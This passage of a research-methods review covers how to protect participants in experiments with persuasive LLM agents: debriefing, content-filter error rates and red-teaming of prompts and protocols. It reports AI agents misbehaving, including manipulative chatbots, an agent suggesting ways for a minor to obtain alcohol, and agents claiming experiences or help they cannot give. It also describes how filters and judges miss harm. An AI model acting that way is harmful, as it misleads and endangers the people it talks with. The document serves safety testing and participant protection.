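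False beliefs about one's own life may last longer. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Oeberst and colleagues in which interviewers used highly suggestive methods to convince people of invented childhood events. The share with a false memory fell from 56% to 23% after a procedure designed to reverse it. A year later, about 25% still accepted or remembered the event, though some of the events may really have happened. Three interviews backed by a parent's supposed testimony influence people more than a ten-minute chat with an agent, so the result is more relevant to agents that talk with someone for weeks about their past.

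People can remember an event without believing it happened. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* used doctored videos to convince people that they had performed certain actions. Debriefing removed the effect on belief but only part of the effect on memory. Greene and colleagues consider these remaining memories less worrying because behavior depends mainly on what people believe.

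Beliefs can also weaken without a debriefing. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs substantially early on, then partly reverted within the same conversation. This means that when belief falls after a debriefing, the correction is not necessarily the cause. The study covered only one session, so it can't show how long persuasion lasts.

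A fair test therefore needs a comparison group that has not yet received the correction. Clayton and colleagues had one because they varied whether participants answered the questions before or after the debriefing, and they still corrected everyone. Costello and colleagues had no such group, although a fall of 15 to 19 points within minutes is probably too large to be just drift.

### Trust, disclosures and decisions

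Correcting a false belief may not return trust to its earlier level. In Costello and colleagues' first study, participants' trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the model argued for the conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 when it argued against it. Trust therefore rose more when the model misled people, and there is no rating from after the debriefing to show whether it fell again.

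Participants can also lose too much trust. Greene and colleagues warn that people who feel foolish or betrayed may trust science less, though they cite studies in which participants were happy to have taken part in deceptive research. Researchers could measure changes in trust directly. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked participants about the competence, honesty and good intentions of AI assistants before a manipulative conversation, and again after revealing the agent's goal.

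Using an agent to debrief participants could also teach them to rely on the kind of system that has just misled them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that people judged news items 21 percentage points more accurately with an AI's help. But by the fourth week, their accuracy in judging new items on their own immediately after using the AI had fallen by 15.3 points. One corrective chat is unlikely to have such a strong effect.

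Correcting a participant's false belief cannot take back what they have already told an agent. Shen and colleagues asked people not to enter names, addresses or passwords, and let them request the removal of their data. However, deleting a researcher's copy does not necessarily delete the model provider's. It is safer to instruct the agent not to ask for private details, and to test whether it follows that instruction.

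Decisions are easier to reverse if the researcher controls the consequences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence participants' views on public policy, investments or dietary supplements. The studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, a third of whom read information cards instead of interacting with the model. Participants could then sign a petition or give up part of a bonus for a donation, an investment or a supplement trial. The nonprofits, funds and supplements did not exist, so no one took a supplement or lost savings because of the agent's advice.

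Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. The quiz could confirm that participants understood the deception, but not that their preferences had returned to normal. Participants gave their final belief ratings before the debriefing, so those ratings can't show whether it corrected their beliefs.

If an agent persuades someone to buy a real product or post a false claim online, a debriefing comes too late. For this reason, Costello and colleagues had people write mock social media posts. Participants who close the browser partway through a conversation miss the debriefing, so the protocol should include a way to send them the correction.

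### Safer designs and their costs

The simplest precaution is to have the agent argue for something unimportant. Standard debriefings work fairly well for trivia, and an invented supplement stops mattering once people know it doesn't exist. However, the results may not carry over to topics people care about. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model's influence differed between policy, finance and health, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their mild scenarios may understate the effects of manipulation in more serious situations.

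Researchers could instead work with false claims that participants already believe. If the agent argues against such a claim, successful persuasion leaves people better informed. But this design doesn't measure how well an agent spreads falsehoods, and results for the two kinds of persuasion differ. In Costello and colleagues' first study, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. If the agent instead argues for the claim, it plants no new false belief but may entrench the existing one, and people who are nearly certain have little room to move on the scale.

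Correcting people during the conversation shortens the time they spend misinformed. Smith and colleagues gave 488 people a manipulative chatbot as an adviser. About half of them saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply warning that it could be manipulative, along with labels on the replies that used manipulative tactics. The beliefs of people who saw these warnings moved 78% less toward the chatbot's goal than the beliefs of people who saw none.

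The labels came from the agent's own plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of human annotators, so this design works best when the researcher controls the agent. After the warning, the study no longer measures how people respond to an agent they trust, which is a considerable scientific drawback. Asking participants to rate their belief just before the warning would capture some of the effect, since the people in Moore and colleagues' study who changed their minds did so early, but asking repeatedly can influence the answers.

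A follow-up check takes time and money, and some participants drop out before it. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) describes an experiment on misconceptions in which researchers contacted participants again after 10 days and two months. By two months, 8% of those who had read a textbook had dropped out, compared with 20% of those who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Uneven dropout like this can bias a comparison between groups. Researchers also have to keep contact details, which makes the study less anonymous.

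By following up with participants, researchers learn whether the correction lasted and can repeat it for anyone who needs it, but they will miss many people. Greene and Murphy's final sample was 37% of those who had completed the original study. At that rate, about 110 participants from a 300-person study would provide usable answers. Even if none of them still held the false belief, the rule of three would give an upper 95% confidence limit of about 2.7% for the rate among people like them. The other 190 might include those who felt most deceived and did not want to hear from the researchers again.

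## Whether content filters suit text that varies from run to run

A debriefing comes after the harm and never reaches everyone, so researchers would rather stop a bad reply before a participant reads it. They usually use a content filter, which checks each message and passes, blocks or replaces it. Bail recommended such filters, with reservations.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

A content filter scores each message in several categories, such as hate, harassment and self-harm. If every score is below its threshold, the study's software shows the message to the participant. Otherwise the software can show a stock line instead, ask the agent for another reply, or alert a person. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) describes a setup in which software settles the clear cases and a person reads messages that score close to the threshold. It adds that Jigsaw, the Google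 unit behind a popular filter called Perspective API, discourages full automation because such models make mistakes.

Lowering the score at which a filter flags a message catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. Providers seldom disclose where they set this threshold. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, inferred from their test results that OpenAI's moderation service labels text as hate speech at a score of about 0.40, and Mistral's at about 0.63. Researchers also should not read the scores as probabilities. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as filters and found all of them overconfident, meaning their verdicts were right less often than their confidence implied.

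The simplest filter is a word list, which flags any message containing a listed term. A researcher can read the whole list, and the filter always produces the same result for the same text. But no list would catch "You clearly didn't think before you typed that," and Fasching and Lelkes note that keyword methods find very little of the hate speech in real data. A trained classifier learns from thousands of labeled examples. It can recognize an insult made of ordinary words, but its developer has usually fixed the categories in advance.

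Researchers can also give a second language model a written policy and the agent's draft, and ask it whether the draft breaks the policy. This is the most flexible method, because the policy can describe what each study forbids. But it is slower, and the model's answer can depend on how the researcher words the policy.

### One prompt, many replies

A content filter on a social network checks fixed text, so every reader of a post sees the same words that passed the filter. A language-model agent can reply differently each time it receives the same prompt, so one acceptable reply doesn't show that the others will be acceptable. In a live study, the filter therefore has to check every reply as the agent writes it.

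Even then, a filter can miss harm that builds up over several messages. If a facilitator politely sides with the same person six times in a row, no single remark would trigger a filter, but the other participants could reasonably feel bullied. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that many safety tests still score one turn at a time. It proposes keeping a running record of the conversation that tracks, for example, how much a user has disclosed and whether the model's refusals are getting weaker.

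Context can also change the meaning of a reply. "Sounds like a good plan" is harmless unless the participant has just proposed to stop taking their medication. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) scores replies from −3 to 3, and gives −2 to a reply if its wording is harmless but it conveys something harmful in the conversation as a whole. A filter that receives only the latest message cannot identify such replies, so researchers should send it the earlier turns too.

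A language model used as a judge may also give different verdicts on the same text. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of a judge's verdicts on individual prompts changed when it repeated the same comparisons. The judge was choosing the better of two answers from closely matched models, which is probably harder than spotting an insult. Hu found that flagging decisions hardly varied across three random seeds when models always gave their most likely verdict. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reports that a judge's average scores barely changed over three reruns. However, individual verdicts can change even when averages stay the same, and this matters because participants read individual replies.

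The wording of the policy seems to be a harder problem to solve. According to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewriting a policy without changing its meaning altered up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the ordinary variation between runs. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and test. In four of them, the swap turned a model that flagged too much into one that flagged too little, or the reverse. Researchers should therefore settle the policy's wording before measuring how well the judge works, and retest the judge after any edit.

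A judge that gives consistent ratings can still make the same mistake as the agent. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a reply to a simulated user who intended self-harm and had the means in hand. Google's Gemini, acting as judge, rated the reply "exemplary" and gave it 5 out of 5, although the reply never clearly told the user to put the object down. A smaller judge built for psychological safety detected the danger.

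Indirect hints of a crisis are especially easy to miss. In provisional results from *InvisibleBench* (2025), four chatbots detected an average of 37% of explicit signs and 14% of masked ones, such as a mention of stockpiling pills. If an agent misses such a hint, a judge based on the same model may well miss it too. A judge from another company might catch it, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different models often give contrasting verdicts on the same input. When the agent and the judge disagree, the researcher has to work out which is right.

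### Filtering 6,000 replies

In the 300-person study, an average of six of the 6,000 replies are harmful. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful replies (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

On average, 0.6 harmful replies would still get through. The chance of at least one would be about 45%, compared with 99.8% without the filter. The filter would also block about 120 of the 5,994 harmless replies. If p is the share of replies that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

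rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

which here is only about 4%. The filter is wrong 24 times out of 25 because harmless replies are so much more common, so that even a small percentage of them outnumbers the harmful ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2% would raise the share of correct flags to 31%.

If the mistaken blocks fell at random, about a third of the participants would have at least one harmless reply blocked. That may not matter much in a chat about charities, but in a conversation about a bereavement, a stock line in place of a sympathetic reply could itself be hurtful.

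The 45% figure assumes that the filter catches or misses each harmful reply independently. But all six replies may stem from one fault in the prompt, such as one that leads the model to invent personal experiences. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the filter catches every reply with this fault and a 10% chance that it catches none. The average number of missed replies is still 0.6, but the chance of missing all six is now 10%.

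Researchers also need many harmful examples to check whether a filter's recall is really 90%. If it catches all of 30 representative harmful replies, it could still miss up to 10% of such replies, by the rule of three. Reading a random sample of the replies that passed the filter is even less informative when harm is rare. For their audit of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations, whether or not any software had flagged them. Even if a sample of that size contains no missed cases, the true rate of missed cases could still be 0.5%. In the 6,000-reply study, a random sample of 600 replies that passed the filter would have only about a 6% chance of including a harmful one.

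### What happens after a block

The software can replace a blocked reply with a fixed line such as "Let's go on to the next question." It can also regenerate the reply until one passes the filter. With regeneration, participants see the agent's usual range of replies without the flagged ones, and the remaining replies become proportionally more common.

For most messages, this makes almost no difference. But suppose a participant has provoked the agent so badly that half of its possible replies are harmful. If the software replaces every blocked reply with a fixed line, the participant has a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one. If the software keeps regenerating, the chance rises to 9%, because each new draft is another opportunity for a harmful reply to slip through. With h as the share of possible replies that are harmful, the formula is

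h(1 − r) / [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

Regeneration therefore weakens the filter in the conversations where participants need it most. Allowing one new attempt and then using the fixed line would limit the chance to about 7%.

Regeneration also changes the agent's manner. Suppose 40% of an agent's possible replies are curt, and the filter flags half of the curt replies and 2% of the others. After regeneration, about 25% of the replies that participants see will be curt. Participants therefore interact with a noticeably milder agent than the one the researcher designed, even though the prompt has not changed.

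Researchers should save every blocked draft along with its scores. Otherwise the transcript will contain only the replies that passed the filter, and an agent that needed five attempts at a reply will look well behaved. Each attempt also delays the reply, and a participant who has just written something personal may wonder why the agent hasn't answered.

### How well existing filters perform

A recall of 90% is realistic for blatant abuse but optimistic for almost everything else. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services on hate-speech datasets. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on messages from simulated users in a mental-health crisis. Hu combined seven existing tests of harmful and harmless text. For *BabelSafe* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues wrote borderline replies in 13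 language settings, based on rules from AI regulations and policy documents.

| Study | Filter | Text | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | Amazon Comprehend | Long comments with explicit hate | 8% | 8% |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Amazon Comprehend | Implied hate | 52% | 7% |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Perspective API | Long comments with explicit hate | 21% | 3% |
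| Hartmann and colleagues | Perspective API | Implied hate | 75% | 1% |
| Nelson and colleagues | OpenAI's moderation service | Crisis messages, their own dataset | 58% | 0.1% |
| Nelson and colleagues | OpenAI's moderation service | Crisis messages, NVIDIA dataset | 12% | 10% |
| Hu | GPT-5.4 mini as judge | Seven safety tests | 19% | 10% |
| Hu | Llama 3.1-8B as judge | Seven safety tests | 8% | 85% |
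| Zhao and colleagues | OpenAI's moderation service | Borderline replies | 99% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | gpt-oss-safeguard, given the rule | Borderline replies | 56% | 0% |

The same filter can work very well on some text and be nearly useless on other text. Amazon's service missed six times as many hateful statements when the hate was implied rather than stated. This is worrying for experiments because ChatGPT's insults tended to be implied in the parking arguments that Tantucci and Culpeper studied. Llama 3.1-8B missed few hateful statements, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including a sentence about how freeing it was to come out to one's parents.

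Open models trained specifically as filters also miss harmful text. In Hu's tests, Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. If Llama Guard 3 missed the same share in the 6,000-reply study, about two harmful replies would get through on average, and the chance of at least one getting through would be 87%.

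Nelson and colleagues also tested a filter made by their employer, Verily Life Sciences, for detecting mental-health crises. It caught about 98% to 99% of crisis messages in both datasets, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.8% on the company's own messages to 14.1% on NVIDIA's. Researchers should therefore expect a filter to perform worse than advertised on their own participants' messages.

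OpenAI's service failed almost completely in the test by Zhao and colleagues. However, they designed the replies to be hard to classify, and many of the rules concern matters that a general moderation service was never meant to cover. Five language models supplied the labels, and human annotators agreed with these about 82% of the time. The result is still relevant because an agent in an experiment is more likely to write something borderline than to use slurs.

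Content filters also handle false claims poorly. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested ShieldGemma on misinformation prompts in eight languages, and the filter flagged between 0% and 6% of the prompts. A general filter would probably do little to stop an agent from inventing a scandal about a charity.

Filter performance also varies by language. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares filters on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. WildGuard, an open filter, scored 74.5 on English replies and 44.4 on Arabic ones. Qwen3Guard, a newer filter, scored about 79 on both. In a study run in both languages, WildGuard would protect Arabic speakers less well than English speakers.

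Newer and larger models may do considerably better than most in the table. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested models on text, images and sound. The best general-purpose model, which had no special training as a filter, scored 91.9 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety, usefulness and reliability. The smallest model scored 80.3 for safety but only 34.5 for usefulness, because it labelled so much harmless content as harmful.

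Researchers who rely on a commercial service can also lose access to it. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after December 31, 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to another tool. A study that uses it and continues into January 2027 will need a new filter with new thresholds, so participants before and after the switch will receive text screened in different ways.

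### A moderator for therapy exercises

Some researchers build their own filter. *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave university students daily exercises in questioning negative thoughts and coping with problems. 38 students completed the 15-day study using a small robot, a chatbot or worksheets. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the replies for the robot and the chatbot, and also acted as a moderator, checking every reply before it appeared on the screen.

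To choose the moderator's prompt, Kian and colleagues wrote more than 200 examples of inappropriate therapist replies in various conversations. They tried several prompts, with and without worked examples, and kept the one that performed best. In that prompt, they gave the moderator the context, asked whether the therapist's advice was problematic, and required a yes or no answer.

Testing a moderator on example replies is much better than relying on a general filter to catch bad replies in therapy. If a moderator caught all of 200 representative bad replies, its miss rate would probably be below 1.5%. But invented examples may be more obvious than an agent's real mistakes, and a prompt will perform better on the examples researchers used to select it than on new ones. Researchers also need harmless examples, because a moderator that flagged everything would catch every bad reply. And since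 GPT-3.5 was both the agent and the moderator, the moderator may have failed to recognize the same problems as the agent.

Checking replies for bad advice also misses other problems. The agent had no memory of earlier sessions, but it sometimes wrote as though it did, and some students believed it. One student found the agent abrupt and too focused on negative emotions. Another left sessions "feeling more upset" after thinking about issues that had not been on their mind. A moderator could approve every reply in such a session because the problem was the conversation as a whole.

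### How blocking distorts a comparison

An experiment on incivility needs some of the text that content filters are designed to remove. Suppose an agent in the hostile condition is meant to send each participant five rude messages, but the filter blocks three. If participants' anger rises in proportion to the number of rude messages, the study will find only 40% of the effect that all five would have had. The researcher might conclude that people hardly mind rudeness from an agent, when most participants received very little of it.

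The filter would also affect some participants more than others. People who provoke the agent get more hostile drafts, so the filter blocks more of the agent's replies to them. Dropping every session with a blocked reply would make this worse, because it would remove the most combative people from the hostile condition while leaving them in the polite one. It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis, report how many replies the filter blocked in each condition, and describe the treatment as the agent and filter together.

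Bias can arise even when neither condition is hostile. Suppose a researcher varies only the agent's stated sexual orientation, and the filter wrongly flags 2% of replies when the agent says it is straight but 10% when it says it is gay. Over 20 replies, 33% of participants in the first condition would have at least one harmless reply blocked, compared with 88% in the second. Any difference in trust might then be a reaction to the interruptions rather than to the agent's stated orientation.

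These rates are invented, but filters do treat groups differently. Hartmann and colleagues found that words such as "gay" and "Muslim" often raised the scores of harmless text above the threshold. In one dataset with 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. All five services also tended to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that criticized hate speech.

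Fasching and Lelkes isolated the effect of the target group by inserting the names of 125 groups into identical hateful sentences. OpenAI's moderation service gave these sentences an average score of 0.81 when the target was Christians and 0.42 when it was "woke people". Mistral's service gave the sentences about "woke people" an average of 0.94. In an experiment that compared insults against two political or religious groups, one filter could therefore block more insults against the first group while another blocked more against the second.

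In group chats, researchers may also want to filter what participants write. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that whether a model classifies text as hate speech can change with the speaker's linguistic identity, at rates that vary across ethnicities. Larger models were more robust. A less robust filter would remove more of some participants' messages because of how they write.

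Researchers can look for these problems by running a pilot in which the filter records what it would block but lets all text through, provided that the pilot participants are colleagues who have agreed to read unfiltered text. If the filter would have blocked far more in one condition, they can adjust the filter before recruiting. If it scores each category separately, researchers studying rudeness can raise the threshold for harassment while keeping strict limits on threats, slurs and encouragement of self-harm.

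### When to filter and when to constrain the agent

If an agent writes freely, a filter is usually worth having. In the 6,000-reply example, it stops nine in ten harmful replies, though it introduces some awkward stock lines. It works at any hour and is most dependable against blatant abuse, which is among the worst things a participant could read. It also blocks insults before they enter the transcript, so they can't make the agent's next reply more hostile.

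A second filter helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent filters with the same accuracy would together catch 99% of harmful replies, which would cut the chance of a miss in the 6,000-reply study to about 6%. They would also block nearly 240 harmless replies. Real filters are unlikely to be fully independent, so the gain would be smaller.

Pre-written replies need no filter, but they cannot respond to anything unexpected. This limitation may not matter for some purposes. In the study by Kian and colleagues, students who used ordinary worksheets reported a large fall in psychological distress over the 15 days, while those who used the chatbot showed no significant change. However, the chatbot and the robot relieved anxiety more within a session. These results are tentative because each group had only 12 to 14 students.

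Researchers can keep more flexibility by having the model choose from a list of approved replies. A reviewer could read 200 replies in an afternoon, and the agent could not invent a trauma or a statistic. It could still choose badly, such as answering "That's great to hear" when someone has mentioned a death, so the list needs a neutral option for when nothing fits. This design would work well for a mediator that only needs a few moves, such as summarizing, inviting a quiet person to speak, or proposing a break. It would not work for measuring how persuasive a model's own arguments are.

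Scripting only the order of a conversation protects participants much less than scripting its words. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* describes a GPT-4o agent that clinicians adapted from a scripted chatbot. When the agent had more freedom, it followed the treatment plan less closely and answered inconsistently, so the developers made it follow seven phases in a set order. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reviews similar systems, including a depression screener whose prompt specifies the order of the questions and how to score the answers. Such prompts keep the conversation on topic, but the model still generates each sentence, so a filter is necessary.

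False positives do less damage if severity scores alert a person instead of blocking replies automatically. In the 6,000-reply study, a person would have about 125 flagged replies to check. This would take about an hour at 30 seconds each, although each participant would have to wait for a decision. Hu tested a more demanding version, in which a person handles the half of all messages where the model's confidence is lowest. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate among the remaining messages fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. For OLMo-2-7B, about a quarter of the remaining verdicts were still wrong, because the model often had high confidence in wrong verdicts.

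Alerts work best for a narrow, serious category of problem. The specialized judge in *aipsy-judge* detected 92% of crises but only 49% of all the failures it was supposed to find, most of which concerned boundaries between the user and the chatbot. It would be reasonable to use such a judge to summon someone when a participant mentions suicide, but it would not reliably keep an agent from becoming overfamiliar. Even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alarms if crises are rare enough. With the accuracy that Nelson and colleagues report for Verily's filter on the company's own data, about 72% of alerts would be correct if 2% of messages indicated a crisis, but only about 11% would be if 0.1% did.

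A language model is most useful as a filter when it is given rules written for the study. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard received the specific rule for each reply and caught 44% of violations, with a false-positive rate that rounded to 0%, while OpenAI's standard service caught 1%. Part of the difference comes from the models themselves, but a general service also has no information about what a particular protocol forbids. For the jersey dispute, the rule could forbid attacks on the seller's character. In the Zurich experiment, a rule against claiming a personal identity or experience could have caught the false claim to be a trauma counselor.

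To test such a rule, the researcher needs labeled replies from the actual agent, including harmless replies and near misses from every experimental condition. The researcher can use some of these replies to improve the rule's wording and the rest to measure recall and false positives once the wording is final. An agent that behaves well in a pilot will produce few violations, so most of the harmful examples will have to come from people who deliberately try to make it misbehave.

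## Adversarial testing of prompts and protocols before recruitment

Adversarial testing means trying to make a system behave harmfully, to find its faults before anyone uses it. AI companies usually call it red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military used the term in the 1960s for staff who modeled the behavior of the Soviet Union.

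Researchers have a smaller testing job than companies with models that millions of people may use for almost anything, because an experiment usually has one or two prompts, a known topic and a known kind of participant. But researchers also have to test the protocol. Even if the agent is polite, a participant who presses the help button needs someone on duty to respond.

### Faults in the prompt

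Some faults come from the persona. An agent that plays a retired police officer may invent arrests and injuries, because a convincing officer would have stories to tell. The goal can also cause faults. If the prompt tells the agent to change the participant's mind but not when to give up, the agent may keep arguing after the participant has asked it to stop.

Researchers can easily overlook missing limits because they tend to write prompts for the conversation they hope for. The prompt for a debate about taxes may include no instructions for a participant who turns out to be 15, or who mentions that losing their job has made them suicidal.

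Other faults appear only in long conversations. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient who compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine. The chatbot accepted the comparison and kept discussing how to feel along the walls, turn after turn, while the patient became more hopeless. A test of three or four messages would have missed this fault because the chatbot would have seemed sympathetic.

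### Faults in the protocol

Researchers can rehearse a protocol much as an office rehearses a fire drill. The table gives four examples.

| Possible fault | Rehearsal | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Screening admits people whom the study should exclude | A colleague answers the recruitment questions as such a person might | The colleague gets in |
| Staff understand a stop rule differently | Several staff members read the same transcripts separately and mark where they would stop | They mark different places |
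| Nobody answers an alert | A colleague sends one during a busy session and another late at night | No reply comes within the promised time |
| A participant who quits misses the debriefing | A colleague closes the browser after the fifth message | The debriefing never arrives |

Screening can fail even if everyone answers honestly. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of AI companions that included 14 days of chat logs, excluded people with prior medical or psychological diagnoses. This criterion keeps out people who report a diagnosis, but not someone with undiagnosed depression. Tests of the agent should therefore cover the kinds of people that screening is meant to exclude.

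Researchers should also test the alert in practice. The consent form in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* said participants could use a "Report Content" feature if something offended or distressed them. Such a feature helps a distressed person only if someone reads the report soon enough, which researchers can check most simply by sending a test report.

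Failures can also arise from the interaction between the prompt and the protocol. An agent prompted to sound caring might tell an upset participant that it has notified the research team, when the software has no means of doing so. The participant would then wait for help while the team remained unaware. A review of the prompt or a drill without the agent might miss this, so at least some rehearsals should use the live agent.

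### Testing an agent that disagrees about politics

Suppose 300 adults will each chat with an agent that argues against their views on immigration and sends each person up to 20 replies.

The researcher starts by listing harms, each described specifically enough that two readers would agree on whether a reply counts. Severe failures might include showing contempt for the participant or their ethnic group, inventing evidence, claiming personal experience, and ignoring a mention of self-harm. A sarcastic remark might count as minor. An agent that gives in spoils the experiment but doesn't hurt anyone, so that failure belongs on a separate list.

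The next step is to define the participant types. Ten types would be reasonable, including someone who insults the agent from the start, someone whose brother was deported, someone who writes only a few words at a time, someone who keeps asking for sources, and someone who wants to stop but is too polite to leave. Each type needs two versions, one in favor of more immigration and one against, because an agent might be patient with one side and condescending to the other.

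Running 15 conversations for each of the 20 versions produces 300 conversations and up to 6,000 replies, as many as the study itself. The model version, settings, content filter and conversation length should all match the study. Even a test of this size gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate for any single type of participant. If none of the 30 conversations with the angry type fails, the true failure rate for such people could still be about 10%.

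A language model can score the conversations first, but people should read every conversation it flags and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which version of the prompt was used. It also helps to include some conversations with a deliberately rude version of the agent to test the scorers. If they miss the rudeness, their finding no problems with the real agent is not evidence that it has none.

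The researcher has to set the pass mark before looking at any results, because minor failures such as sarcastic remarks are easy to excuse when recruitment is about to start. The pass mark could be no severe failures, and minor failures in at most three of the 300 conversations. An agent with minor failures in 0.5% of conversations would meet the limit on minor failures about 93% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would still meet it about 15% of the time.

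If the agent fails, the researcher revises the prompt and reruns everything, including the types that went well, because a revision that improves one behavior can make other results worse. Steenstra and colleagues gave a GPT-5 model either a minimal prompt or a detailed one for motivational interviewing, a counseling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. The detailed prompt included instructions for handling crises, and the model assessed risk more often with it. Yet its simulated patients had 362 adverse outcomes, compared with 217 for the minimal prompt.

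Each rerun of the test is another chance to pass by luck. If the revisions achieve nothing and the failure rate stays at 2%, the chance of meeting the condition for minor failures at least once in five attempts is about 56%. The researcher can reduce this risk by keeping a few participant types out of the revision process and using them only in a final run. The study's report should also give the number of attempts. After several failures, using a less sensitive topic or a list of approved replies may work better than revising the prompt again.

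### Who should do the testing

The researchers are a natural choice of testers because they know the protocol and can start immediately. But they also know how the conversation is supposed to go, and they have a conflict of interest because they want the study to go ahead. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues see a similar conflict in companies, where an internal team may never recommend blocking a release.

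Testers may also find it harder to notice harm while they are playing a participant. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues (2026) tested a talking avatar that resembled a male psychiatrist and ran on GPT-4o. Two psychotherapists each held 12 conversations of about three minutes with it, half about suicide and half about alcohol or drugs. They used six kinds of question, from requests for statistics to personal stories. Two other psychotherapists then watched the recordings and rated the avatar's replies.

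The raters found critical replies in seven of the 24 conversations (29%) and highly critical ones in three (12.5%). All the highly critical replies concerned alcohol. When a user who claimed to be underage asked about getting alcohol for a birthday, the agent suggested that the user's parents could buy it, and later that an adult sister could. The agent gave this advice even though its prompt told it to avoid advice that could lead to harmful health practices, so such an instruction does not guarantee safe replies.

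The two psychotherapists who had talked to the agent noticed none of this and gave it the lowest possible score for risky information after every conversation. Rolvien and colleagues suggest that the testers may have become absorbed in the conversation, but the raters also used a different questionnaire and had less professional experience. With 24 conversations, the 29% is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 15% to 49%). Each rater also watched a different tester's recordings, so the study can't show how well two raters would agree about the same conversation. The results are still a good reason to have someone other than the tester do the scoring.

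Subject experts notice errors that sound plausible to everyone else. The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* describes an October 2023 event in which 40 postgraduates in health and climate science spent two hours trying to get Meta's Llama 2 to produce misinformation. The model generally resisted well-known falsehoods about COVID-19 and climate change. It did much worse on specialized questions, and in one case wrote that long COVID does not exist. Llama 2 is now very old, but expert testers probably still have this advantage. For the immigration study, a labor economist could spot an invented finding about wages that a psychologist would miss.

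People who have experienced a particular prejudice can recognize subtler harms than others can. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many people regard as inferior to those from universities in Seoul. The testers drew on discrimination they had faced to find biased replies. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. For the same reason, immigrants would be valuable testers for the immigration study.

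Adversarial testing can hurt the testers, though. Kim and colleagues' testers reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, although they also felt empowered by helping to protect others. The recruitment notice had warned of offensive content. Seven applicants with symptoms such as disturbed sleep or hypervigilance received information about counseling instead of a place in the study. Excluding them was sensible, but the people whom offensive replies might hurt most did not take part, so such a test may understate the harm.

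Testers who never talk to the agent can also be distressed by what they read. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used models for both the attacks and the scoring, but still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the results. People who score or check results need a warning, breaks and the right to stop, just as participants do.

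### Models playing participants

Few teams could find people to hold 300 test conversations after every revision. A language model can hold them overnight, and nobody gets hurt if the agent behaves badly. Steenstra and colleagues add that a person playing a patient can't have an adverse event from the therapy, so role-play may miss harm that builds up slowly. Their simulated patients had numerical scores for feelings such as hopelessness, and a separate software step updated these scores after each turn.

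*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with simulated users on a larger scale, in 132 scenarios from areas such as healthcare, finance and education. In one, a user tries to convince a smart-home agent that the smoke in the kitchen is not from a fire. The researchers wrote 21 of the scenarios and checked the other 111, which GPT-4o had adapted from earlier safety tests. GPT-4o also simulated the agents' tools, scored the results and played the users, some of whom were malicious.

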